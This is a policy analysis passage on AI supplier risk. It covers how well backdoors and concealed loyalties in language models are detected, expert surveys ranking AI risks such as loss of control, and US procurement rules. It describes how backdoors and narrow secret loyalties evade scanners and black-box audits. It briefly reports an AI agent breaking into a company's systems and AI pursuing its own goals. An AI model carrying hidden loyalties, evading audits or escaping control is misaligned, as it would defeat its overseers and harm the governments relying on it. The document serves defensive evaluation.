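The perfect score for large language models is less impressive than it looks. The test set contained only 12 models, and NIST included a model with a backdoor only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. One of the winning methods searched for a fixed sentence that the model had learned to produce. This method would probably not help much against a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code would be different each time.

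The evaluators then tried the four best detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less reliably. All four had scored 1.00 in the original round, but their results now varied widely, and the worst result was little better than guessing. The same change made much less difference in a round with smaller question-answering models, where the median score fell by less than 0.05. An attacker might accept an unreliable trigger if many people use the model, since it would only have to work occasionally.

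False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake these for backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that attackers can exploit them too. A buyer who finds one should fix it or reject the model, but can't conclude that anyone planted it.

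Removing a backdoor is even harder. The programme scored repairs by how much of the backdoor they removed and how much of the model's ability they preserved, with 1 as a perfect score. The best method for image models scored above 0.9, but the best score for large language models on the programme's leaderboard in December 2024 was 0.52.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem, and that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This conclusion is more pessimistic than their scores, but the largest models they tested had nine billion weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's R1. The programme also didn't cover advanced reasoning models or agents, the systems a ministry is now most likely to want.

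### Newer scanning methods

Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models in February 2026. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, which means testers can sometimes get a model to repeat them. Microsoft said the scanner needs access to the weights and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, much the same limitation as in TrojAI.

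*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a more recent method that finds triggers without running the model. It ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how suspicious the weights make it look. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But the two models were tiny by current standards, with roughly 360 million weights each. The method was also less reliable when the attacker had trained the model to evade it, because traces of the trigger remained but were no longer ranked first.

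A customer of a closed service can't examine the model's weights and can only test it by prompting it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt makes this more effective. Across six models, this method triggered a backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of model and starting prompt (19.2%), while repeating the same prompt did so in only one combination. On one of the six models, neither method triggered a backdoor.

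A backdoor may be easier to catch when it is used. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a method for detecting, as the model runs, inputs that contain a trigger. On a version of Meta's Llama with eight billion weights and a simple trigger, the method scored at least 0.987 on the scale used in TrojAI. A ministry could use such a monitor to stop a suspicious request before the model acts on it, but only if the ministry runs the model itself.

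These methods can help decide which models need a closer look, but none can certify that a model has no hidden behaviour. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) states the same limit for a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence. Published detection rates come mostly from tests on backdoors that researchers planted themselves. An intelligence service could try its backdoor against every public scanner before releasing the model, so the backdoor is probably less likely to be caught than these rates suggest.

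### Models with a concealed loyalty

A developer's own country may also have reason to worry about hidden behaviour. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argued that AI systems secretly loyal to one leader could help a small group seize power. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems loyal to the plotters did more of the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people would be able to stop the coup.

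Unlike a simple backdoor, which has a fixed trigger and response, a concealed loyalty makes a model favour a particular person or organisation in many situations. An insider at the developer could plant one. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates insider threats as moderately likely and singles out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. The paper adds that American prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that no court has tested whether the act covers employees who misuse legitimate access.

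Vetting the supplier offers little protection here, because the company may be domestic, well regarded and unaware of what one of its own people has done. A buyer who trusts the company is relying on its internal controls, and the people best placed to plant a hidden loyalty may also run those controls.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether an auditor would notice hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger made test models that favoured a particular politician in some conversations and otherwise behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out. Auditors who could only question the models never found the loyalty if they didn't know whom the model favoured, even when they knew what kind of conversation would bring it out.

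Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique worked 17% of the time on one model and less often on the others. Telling the auditors everything created a risk of false positives, because unaltered models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

In principle, an auditor could test every possible beneficiary in every likely situation. Lamerton and Roger used 20 automated conversations for each combination, so testing 100 possible beneficiaries in 100 situations would take 200,000 conversations, and the auditor might still have left out the right name. They think methods that look inside the model may work better, but they didn't test any. The loyalty in their experiment was narrow and fairly crude. A broader loyalty might be easier to notice because it would show up more often, but a better-funded attacker might hide a loyalty more skilfully.

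Nobody has publicly documented a concealed loyalty in the weights of a released model, but two real incidents partly resemble this. Reese and colleagues cite reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of its models, which suggests that even junior staff can do damage, though few details are public. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. Users could find that bias because it was a written instruction that the chatbot would repeat, and there would have been no such text if someone had trained the bias into the weights.

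### Does weak testing justify excluding Chinese models?

Supporters of exclusion can make a good argument from these results. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a trusted supplier's model contains a backdoor and a 20% chance that a distrusted supplier's does (both figures are invented). The table gives the chance of a backdoor after each model passes a test, assuming the test never raises a false alarm.

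| Chance of a backdoor before testing | After passing a test that finds 90% of backdoors | After passing a test that finds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (trusted supplier) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 20% (distrusted supplier) | 2.4% | 16.7% |

If a distrusted model passes a strong test, its estimated chance of sabotage falls close to the trusted model's level before testing. Passing a weak test changes the estimate very little, so the buyer's judgement still depends on its opinion of the supplier. A 16.7% chance of sabotage is too high for a model that will help run a power grid when a good alternative exists.

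But the 20% has to come from evidence about the supplier, not from the weakness of the tests, which is the same for every supplier. For Chinese developers, that evidence is mainly their government's legal power over them and its record of espionage. It justifies a higher figure than for a company in an allied country, but nobody knows how much higher. An Indian ministry might reasonably give American and Chinese developers similar figures, and weak testing would then be a reason to distrust both.

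People other than the developer could also tamper with a model, whatever the developer's nationality. Developers train on text from the open internet, so an outsider can try to plant a backdoor in an honest company's model by publishing text for the company to collect. Reese and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers tried to trick people into downloading an altered model by giving it nearly the same name as a real one. A ministry that buys only American models therefore still has to check for both kinds of tampering.

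Because testing can't reliably find backdoors, a buyer with separate grounds to distrust a supplier has reason to exclude it from the most sensitive work. The weakness of testing doesn't show that Chinese weights are more likely to contain a backdoor. Buyers also have reason to limit what any model can do unsupervised, since an undetected backdoor may then be unable to do much harm.

### Does the lack of known cases justify accepting them?

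The opposite argument is that after years of public releases, somebody would have found a backdoor if developers were planting them. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but warn that this doesn't guarantee safety.

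The lack of known cases is good evidence that there are no crude backdoors affecting many users. Thousands of people run and modify the popular open-weight models, so someone would probably have found one by now. It is only weak evidence against a backdoor aimed at one ministry and saved for a crisis, because that backdoor might never have been triggered and nobody would have had anything to notice.

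Testing is enough for a company that wants a model to sort customer complaints, since a saboteur has little reason to use a rare backdoor on it. A defence ministry needs more assurance, because it is the kind of target a saboteur would save a backdoor for. The ministry also can't learn much from ordinary users' good experience with the model, because their prompts may never contain the trigger.

### What training records and data would add

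An auditor with the training data can look for the examples that planted the behaviour instead of guessing at the trigger. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random conversations from their training data and rate how worrying each one was. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When planted examples made up about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was. This worked much better than questioning the finished models, and finding a single planted example would be enough to start an investigation.

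The method becomes harder to use as the planted examples get rarer. In the 3% case, the two wrongly flagged conversations were 2% of those the monitor read. If that rate held across a million conversations, investigators would have to check about 20,000 false alarms, perhaps to find ten planted examples. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write examples that look harmless.

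Saved copies of the model from earlier stages of training would also help. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect when they could compare an adapted model with the original, because they could focus on what had changed. Records of who changed the data, and when, would make it harder for an insider to act alone. Thapa and colleagues recommend tracking provenance and keeping an AI bill of materials. A buyer could then see what went into a system, but not whether the developer had tampered with its own part.

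Auditing training records works only if the records are real. A dishonest developer could hand over a copy of the data with the evidence removed, so auditors would need to confirm that the data they received produced the model's weights, for example by repeating part of the training. That is expensive and requires the developer's cooperation.

Neither Chinese nor American suppliers are clearly easier to test for hidden behaviour. DeepSeek publishes its weights, which a ministry can scan, but not its training data. The leading American developers usually publish neither, so their customers can only question the model. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who did this found nothing unless they knew whom the model served. A government can make access to weights and records a condition of a large contract, and an American company may agree in order to win the business. The government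 has much less leverage over a developer whose model it downloaded for free.

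## Which risks experts rank highest

Governments can't use tests to determine how likely it is that a model contains a hidden fault, or how far to trust the developer. Officials have to rely partly on judgement, so it's useful to know what experienced people fear most. Researchers published two large surveys on this in 2026, one of American national security practitioners and one of AI specialists from 37 countries. Both groups put deliberate misuse at or near the top. Misuse involves both control-and-access risk and model risk, so this result makes it hard to rank one above the other.

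### The survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, collected answers from 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former National Security Council staff. About 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

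IST found these people through professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 to anyone who finished the survey. This is a sensible way to reach a group that rarely answers surveys, but it probably attracted people who already thought AI was important. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the work, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute has a position on one of the survey's main subjects, though IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions.

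IST asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats from AI to American national security. Adversarial misuse, such as using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of them. Automated disinformation came next with 51%. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third with 39% each.

Each expert had three choices, so the percentages for all the options could add up to 300. These four add up to 201, so up to a third of the choices went to other threats, and no more than 39% of experts chose any one of those. Misuse was the only threat that a large majority chose.

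TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* suggests one reason governments notice such threats first. Cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons fit security agencies' existing responsibilities, so it's easy to decide who should deal with them. Practitioners may rank misuse highest partly because it resembles the work they know. They could still be right, but their answers on narrower subjects are worth examining too for this reason.

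### How the ranking changes by field

Forty-two people answered the optional section on nuclear weapons. Of these, 62% put wrong or ambiguous recommendations from an AI system among their top three risks, and the same share included the tendency of people under time pressure to accept whatever a machine recommends. The difficulty of understanding how a system reached its answer was in the top three for 52%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these respondents worried more about flawed machine judgement and excessive trust in it than about sabotage.

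The 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section were more worried about attackers. Of these, 52% rated AI's ability to help find and exploit software flaws a critical risk, a much larger share than for any other cyber risk on the list. Of the 25 who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 52% thought AI favoured attack over defence, and 12% thought it favoured defence.

The differences make sense. A warning system that mistakes birds for missiles is dangerous even if a loyal company built it, while a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous mainly if the wrong person can use it. A defence ministry might therefore reasonably rank model risk first for nuclear warning and access first for biology, a difference that a single overall ranking would hide.

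Every respondent answered about military uses of AI in general. The most common concern, which 62% placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. This fits neither kind of risk well, because a perfectly reliable model from a trusted supplier could still cause the problem, and its reliability might even make commanders more willing to speed up. The next two concerns were weapons that kill without human authorisation and adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority.

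Small majorities of respondents also wanted to prohibit the military from using AI in lethal weapons that act without human authorisation (56%) and for mass surveillance (52%). These are close to the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon, so Anthropic's position had considerable support among people with government experience.

### Dependence on American suppliers

Suppliers came up often when IST asked what the national security community most misunderstood about AI, although none of the four leading threats involves a supplier reading a customer's data or cutting off its service. Many respondents complained that the government lacks in-house technical experts and has to believe what AI companies tell it. One described the government as "increasingly solely reliant on major tech companies" and paying exorbitant prices. Cybersecurity Dive made this a main point of its report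 on the survey, because such dependence could let companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

This is a control-and-access risk, but the suppliers are mostly American, so excluding Chinese models wouldn't reduce it and could increase it by leaving the government with fewer companies to choose from. The remedy respondents had in mind was for the government to test models itself, which would make it less dependent on sellers' descriptions. Testing is also the usual remedy for model risk.

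A few answers concerned international risks. One respondent thought the decisive competition might be over which models governments, armed forces and businesses in other countries adopt as their standard. Others mentioned the theft of model weights, which they blamed on poor cybersecurity.

Respondents rated testing and evaluation highest among six ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, and international coordination lowest. The report gives the share who rated testing and evaluation highly effective or nearly so as 74% in one place and 79% in another. The six didn't include a rule about suppliers, so the result shows confidence in testing but not a preference for testing over excluding suppliers.

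### Loss of control

IST also asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. But a quarter of respondents gave 15% or less, and another quarter gave 75% or more. The answers clustered towards the two ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

The median respondent put the probability of loss of control within ten years at about one in three, but the Institute for Security and Technology's own web page, *AI and the Future of National Security*, states that 33% of respondents expected it. The median also doesn't support Tkeshelashvili's statement at the launch, reported by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate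 outside human control in that time.

Respondents thought a catastrophe much less likely. IST defined this as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Fewer than half of respondents gave it a probability of at least 5%, and 26% gave it at least 10%. Many respondents seem to have imagined AI escaping human control without killing millions. Some written answers support this reading by describing oversight slowly weakening as officials forget what they have handed over to machines and lose the skill to do it themselves.

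Another widely quoted figure is that 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both underlying questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took the survey. Many of those who didn't give definite answers to both were unwilling or unable to name an acceptable level, and nobody knows whether they would have set it above or below the risk.

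The question closest to the summer's incidents was about an AI system that goes beyond its intended limits in cyberspace. Among the cybersecurity respondents, 28% were somewhat confident that operators could regain control, and none were highly confident. The largest group, 48%, said that regaining control depended entirely on how people had built and set up the system. That answer divides responsibility between model and operator much as the later investigations did.

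### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The study by Saeri and colleagues, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. The method is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding while leaving the real ones visible.

The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but had no influence on the analysis.

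The experts rated 24 risks over five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Severe" harm, at level 4, could mean up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or harm that is hard to measure, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

Each expert divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely each seemed. If an expert gave 20 points to catastrophic harm, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial, 15 to minor and 5 to negligible, the expected severity would be 0.20 × 5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.45. The five highest-rated risks all scored close to 3.45. The table gives the averages, assuming governments and companies take no new precautions.

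| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race to release AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

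Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and the intervals for catastrophe overlap, so the results don't show that the experts considered dangerous capabilities worse than power centralisation. The intervals describe only the uncertainty in the panel's average opinion, not how often such catastrophes would happen. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

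AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes was outside the top five for severity, but the experts' estimates put it among the leading risks for the chance of causing a catastrophe. They thought precautions would reduce that chance by eight percentage points, to 9%, which implies about 17% without precautions. The 17% figure is roughly the same as for competitive dynamics and higher than for false information.

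Security weaknesses in AI systems, which tied for third in the IST survey, were also outside the Delphi top five. The Delphi experts still gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with sensible precautions.

Such precautions reduced the estimate for competitive dynamics from about 17% to 7%, and for power centralisation from 18% to 11%. Making a model safer doesn't change who owns it, and one expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it.

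### Who rated what

Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. Eighty described themselves as specialists in power centralisation, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. The severity ranking therefore compares ratings from different groups of people. If specialists in one subject are more pessimistic than specialists in another, their subject will rank higher for that reason alone.

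A separate question avoids this problem by letting every respondent see all 24 risks and choose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of respondents, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Neither security weaknesses nor AI pursuing its own goals made the top five.

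These figures are lower than IST's 72% for misuse because the experts were choosing three risks from a list of 24. Random choices would include any given risk 12.5% of the time, so 26.8% is about twice the rate expected by chance. The experts' choices were spread across many risks, so the low figures don't mean they were unworried.

The experts also rated who was responsible for preventing harm. They put most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and much less on companies that provide computing power, cloud services or data. One expert argued for intervening early, at the developer, and compared AI with social media, where it is better to intervene with the platform than with individual users. Another disagreed with the low rating for cloud companies because they decide which models are available and at what price.

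The majority view supports work on the models themselves, but the experts were answering a question about AI in general rather than a ministry's choice of host. A ministry with secret documents may reasonably hold its cloud company more responsible than the experts did.

### Weapons and dangerous capabilities

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that two of their categories, weapons and dangerous capabilities, overlap. In a footnote, they assign a harm to the weapons category if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and to dangerous capabilities if it could also happen by accident or because a system pursued the wrong goal. Dangerous capabilities include deceiving people, attacking computers and self-copying.

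An AI system that can break into computer networks could pose both kinds of risk. A criminal could use it to attack a hospital, or the system might break into the hospital on its own because that seemed the quickest way to finish a task. Both break-ins require the same skill, but the second can happen without a criminal having access to the system.

On the two-way test, dangerous capabilities are mainly a model risk, because a model without the skill prevents both deliberate and accidental attacks, while a trusted owner who lets only trusted people use the system prevents only deliberate ones. Weapons and cyberattacks, like other misuse, are a mix of the two kinds of risk.

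The experts gave the two risks almost the same severity and chance of catastrophe, which suggests they didn't consider malicious people much more dangerous than the capabilities themselves. This is weak evidence, though, because the capabilities category also includes misuse, and some experts may have been thinking of the same attack when they rated both.

### Sorting the surveys' answers by kind of risk

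The next table applies the two-way test to the leading items in both surveys. It also includes the two Delphi items outside the top five that relate most directly to model risk. "Neither" means the harm could continue after a change of owner and after a change of model.

| Item | Result | Kind of risk | How another reader could sort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse | IST: 72% | Mixed | Control-and-access, if the main fear is that hostile states will have powerful AI |
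| Automated disinformation | IST: 51% | Mixed | Control-and-access, if the host of a popular chatbot is spreading it |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | IST: 39% | Model | Mixed, if a supplier may have planted them |
| People ceding agency to AI | IST: 39% | Neither | Model, if the harm comes from the AI's bad decisions |
| Dangerous capabilities | Delphi: 3.49 | Model | Mixed, because misuse is one route to harm |
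| Competitive dynamics | Delphi: 3.49 | Neither | Model, because the race matters mainly if it produces unsafe systems |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Delphi: 3.49 | Mixed | Model, if access controls are bound to fail eventually |
| Power centralisation | Delphi: 3.47 | Control-and-access | Neither, because much of the harm is economic inequality |
| False or misleading information | Delphi: 3.44 | Model | Mixed, if state censorship of the training data caused it |
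| AI pursuing its own goals | Delphi: outside the top five | Model | Mixed, if somebody trained the goals into it |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | Delphi: outside the top five | Model | Mixed, because the category includes hardware and programming tools |

Power centralisation is the only item here that is mainly about who owns or controls AI. The experts define it as wealth and power collecting around whoever owns powerful systems, wherever they are, and their definition is at least as much about inequality as about security. That makes it a different risk from the one the House chairmen and the critics of DeepSeek describe, since someone worried about a handful of American companies could choose it as readily as someone worried about Beijing.

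More of the items are about the model, but counting them is a poor way to settle the argument because whoever writes a list decides how finely to divide each subject. The Delphi list has separate entries for dangerous capabilities, security weaknesses, unreliable systems, systems that nobody can interpret and systems that pursue their own goals, but none for a supplier cutting off a customer. An expert who feared that most had no obvious place to record it.

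How misuse is classified matters most. If a reader moves adversarial misuse from "mixed" to "control-and-access", the IST survey seems to clearly support restricting access. But the respondents named a threat without naming a remedy, so a reader who thinks determined enemies will always get hold of a good model could use the same 72% to argue for models that can't help them.

An expert's vote for adversarial misuse also does not imply support for excluding foreign suppliers, because a hacker abroad could still use DeepSeek even if every American agency removed it.

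### Why the surveys can't settle the priority

Broad options have an advantage when people may choose only three. "Adversarial misuse" covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and more, so everyone worried about any of these could choose it. If IST had listed biological weapons and cyberattacks separately, each would probably have scored less than 72%, and it is unclear whether misuse would still have come first.

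All of IST's respondents were based in the United States, whose companies make most of the leading models, so they had less reason than a French or Indian official to fear that a foreign government would order a supplier to cut off their access. The Delphi panel was more international, but 79% of the panelists whose region is known came from Europe or North America. Neither survey provides much evidence about how officials in Africa, Latin America or most of Asia would rank the risks.

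The surveys are also not completely independent of each other. Tkeshelashvili is first author on the IST report and one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, most of whom were participants in that study. One person can't have changed the result much, but AI policy is a small field whose members read the same reports and attend the same conferences. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no contact would be.

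The timing is a bigger problem, because both groups of respondents judged what AI systems might do by themselves before the summer's best-known examples became public. IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July, one day before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The Delphi panel had finished eight months earlier.

IST's respondents had, however, already seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic in March, and those who answered after 12 June could have known that an American order had shut off two of its models. Recent events had given them more reason to think about who controls AI than about how it behaves, yet no supplier risk reached the top four. The same people might rank loss of control higher today. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili's own advice to keep the survey's closing date in mind when reading the findings. Repeating the survey with the same respondents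 would show how much the incidents changed their minds.

The main difficulty, which better timing wouldn't solve, is that neither survey has published findings from a question that makes people choose between a trusted supplier and a well-behaved model. Such a question wouldn't be hard to write. It could ask which of two agents a ministry should use to read and answer its email. One comes from a distrusted foreign developer, runs on the ministry's own servers and has resisted every hijacking attempt. The other comes from a trusted domestic company, but attackers hijacked it in one test out of ten.

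Researchers could then vary the failure rate and see when people switched away from the domestic model. An official who still prefers it when it fails half the time is more concerned about who supplies the model than how it behaves, and the reverse is true of one who switches at one failure in a hundred. Asking the same people about an email agent, a nuclear warning system and a tool for summarising the news would show whether their priority depends on what the system is used for.

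## How governments divide the work between supplier rules and model testing

Governments usually have one office that decides which suppliers the state may buy from and another that tests how models behave. They rarely ask one official to weigh a supplier's trustworthiness against a model's behavior. The American government has examined both DeepSeek as a supplier and the behavior of its models, with little formal connection between the two examinations.

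### DeepSeek as a supplier

The Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose recommendation led to the order against DeepSeek, judges suppliers. Its rules, in eCFR's *Part 201-1* (2021), let it open a review when a member refers a supplier, when an agency head asks in writing, or when anyone else sends information the council finds credible. The council then considers ten listed factors and any others it thinks relevant.

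Some factors concern control, such as a foreign government's influence over the supplier, the laws of the countries where the supplier operates, and whether the product sends data abroad. Others, including the product's features, its integrity and any weakness an attacker could exploit, allow for evidence about a model. The rules don't authorise an order based solely on foreign ownership.

The rules define a supply chain risk as the danger that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on its users or disrupt its operation. The definition covers a supplier that reads prompts or plants a backdoor. It probably also covers a model that strangers can easily hijack, even if the developer was merely careless. It seems harder to apply to a model that invents facts when nobody has interfered with it.

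A recommendation has to summarise the evidence, including any significant evidence against it, and explain why milder measures wouldn't work. The supplier has 30 days to reply. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence then each decide for their own part of the government. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, each may adopt, change or decline the recommendation. The supplier can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Agencies must obey an order unless they get an exception.

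Congress created this power in 2018, but nobody published an order under it until September 2025, when the intelligence agencies excluded the Swiss company Acronis. The DeepSeek orders were therefore among the first uses of the power.

### DeepSeek's models in the laboratory

CAISI tests models, but its instructions also mention foreign governments. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name in June 2025, he told it to assess American and adversary systems and to look for backdoors and malign foreign influence. It can download open weights without permission. For closed American models, it relies on voluntary agreements with developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

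CAISI's findings have no legal force, so an agency may keep using a model that did badly or refuse one that did well. Their effect therefore depends on whether people trust CAISI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and cited an independent index that showed a steady gap between American and Chinese models, whereas CAISI found a widening one.

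The council's rules don't require it to consult CAISI. NIST, of which CAISI is part, has a seat on the council, but the rules mention only NIST's advice on standards and guidelines. The council may ask any agency for information, and the agency must supply what it can. An agency that finds a substantial supply chain risk must report it without being asked.

If CAISI's tests convinced the Commerce Department that a model posed a substantial risk, the department would have to tell the council. The rules don't require it to report good results, so the council might learn that a model had resisted every attack only by asking. CAISI doesn't have to use the council's evidence, and may never see it, because the council decides what to share and some of its material is secret.

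CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation almost ten months before the civilian order, but it's unclear whether CAISI's hijacking tests influenced the decision. The technical evidence in ExecutiveGov's account is research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, and MeriTalk mentions "forensic analyses" of security and privacy flaws. Neither describes the hijacking tests. A court reviewing the order would see those tests only if they were in the council's recommendation or the secretary had relied on them.

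### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a new AI strategy, which is the clearest official statement about priorities. It opens with President Trump's aim of American "dominance" in AI (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told commanders that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

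He didn't define alignment in that passage. If he meant what AI researchers mean by it, he ranked one kind of model risk below the risk of delay. He didn't compare model risk with the risk of a hostile supplier, so a department could follow his advice and still refuse every Chinese model.

The strategy also dealt with control, because it directed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused these terms the following month. The strategy also aimed to give the military new models within 30 days of their public release. That speed may be sensible for a tool that drafts memos, but it leaves little time to test an agent that will work on classified networks.

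### The June memorandum

Trump's instructions to the national security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June. Its Assurance pillar, one of four, covers both kinds of risk in a single paragraph. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

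The memorandum enforces the two requirements differently, although the paragraph doesn't rank them. Agency heads must end contracts with suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, but they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing models.

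The memorandum doesn't mention CAISI. It has the security agencies themselves work on testing methods for the military and intelligence systems where a bad model could do the most damage. The agencies know these systems best, but they are also under orders to adopt AI quickly, and some of the methods may be classified, which could prevent outsiders from checking their work.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC has some grounds for concern. The memorandum cancels a Biden-era policy and its guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI, including removing humans from critical steps in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The memorandum contains no such list, though it requires officials to write a replacement policy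 within 90 days and to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

### Voluntary tests and pressure on Chinese models

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an order on testing commercial models before their release. Under the order, the government asks some developers for 30 days to examine a new frontier model, but requires no licence or permit (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry. The NSA will run classified benchmarks under the signed order (Ropes & Gray, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the government may also build on CAISI's evaluations.

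Ten days after that order asked developers to cooperate with testing, the government used export controls to make Anthropic restrict access to two models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the export controls as a licensing system in all but name.

Officials have also discussed restricting Chinese models across the private economy. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, says that the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House have considered several measures since 2025, including putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and imposing security requirements and legal liability on American companies that host the models. The Commerce Department had drafted rules by summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Supporters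 of restrictions regained influence after White House staff changes and the release of Kimi K3.

A source close to the government told Axios that a formal ban wasn't necessary, because procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure would be "slower and more durable". Dean Ball of OpenAI had similarly predicted that officials could create enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models, but not so much that the big cloud companies stopped hosting them, since start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

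Pressure of this kind avoids the safeguards in both established routes. A warning can scare off a bank even if the council has not given the developer 30 days to reply and CAISI has not published a test that others can criticise. Such pressure may still be justified if officials hold secret evidence of a serious flaw. But American developers, including Ball's employer, benefit most from such uncertainty, which is a good reason to ask for public evidence.

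### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, wherever they are based. The law calls these "models with systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

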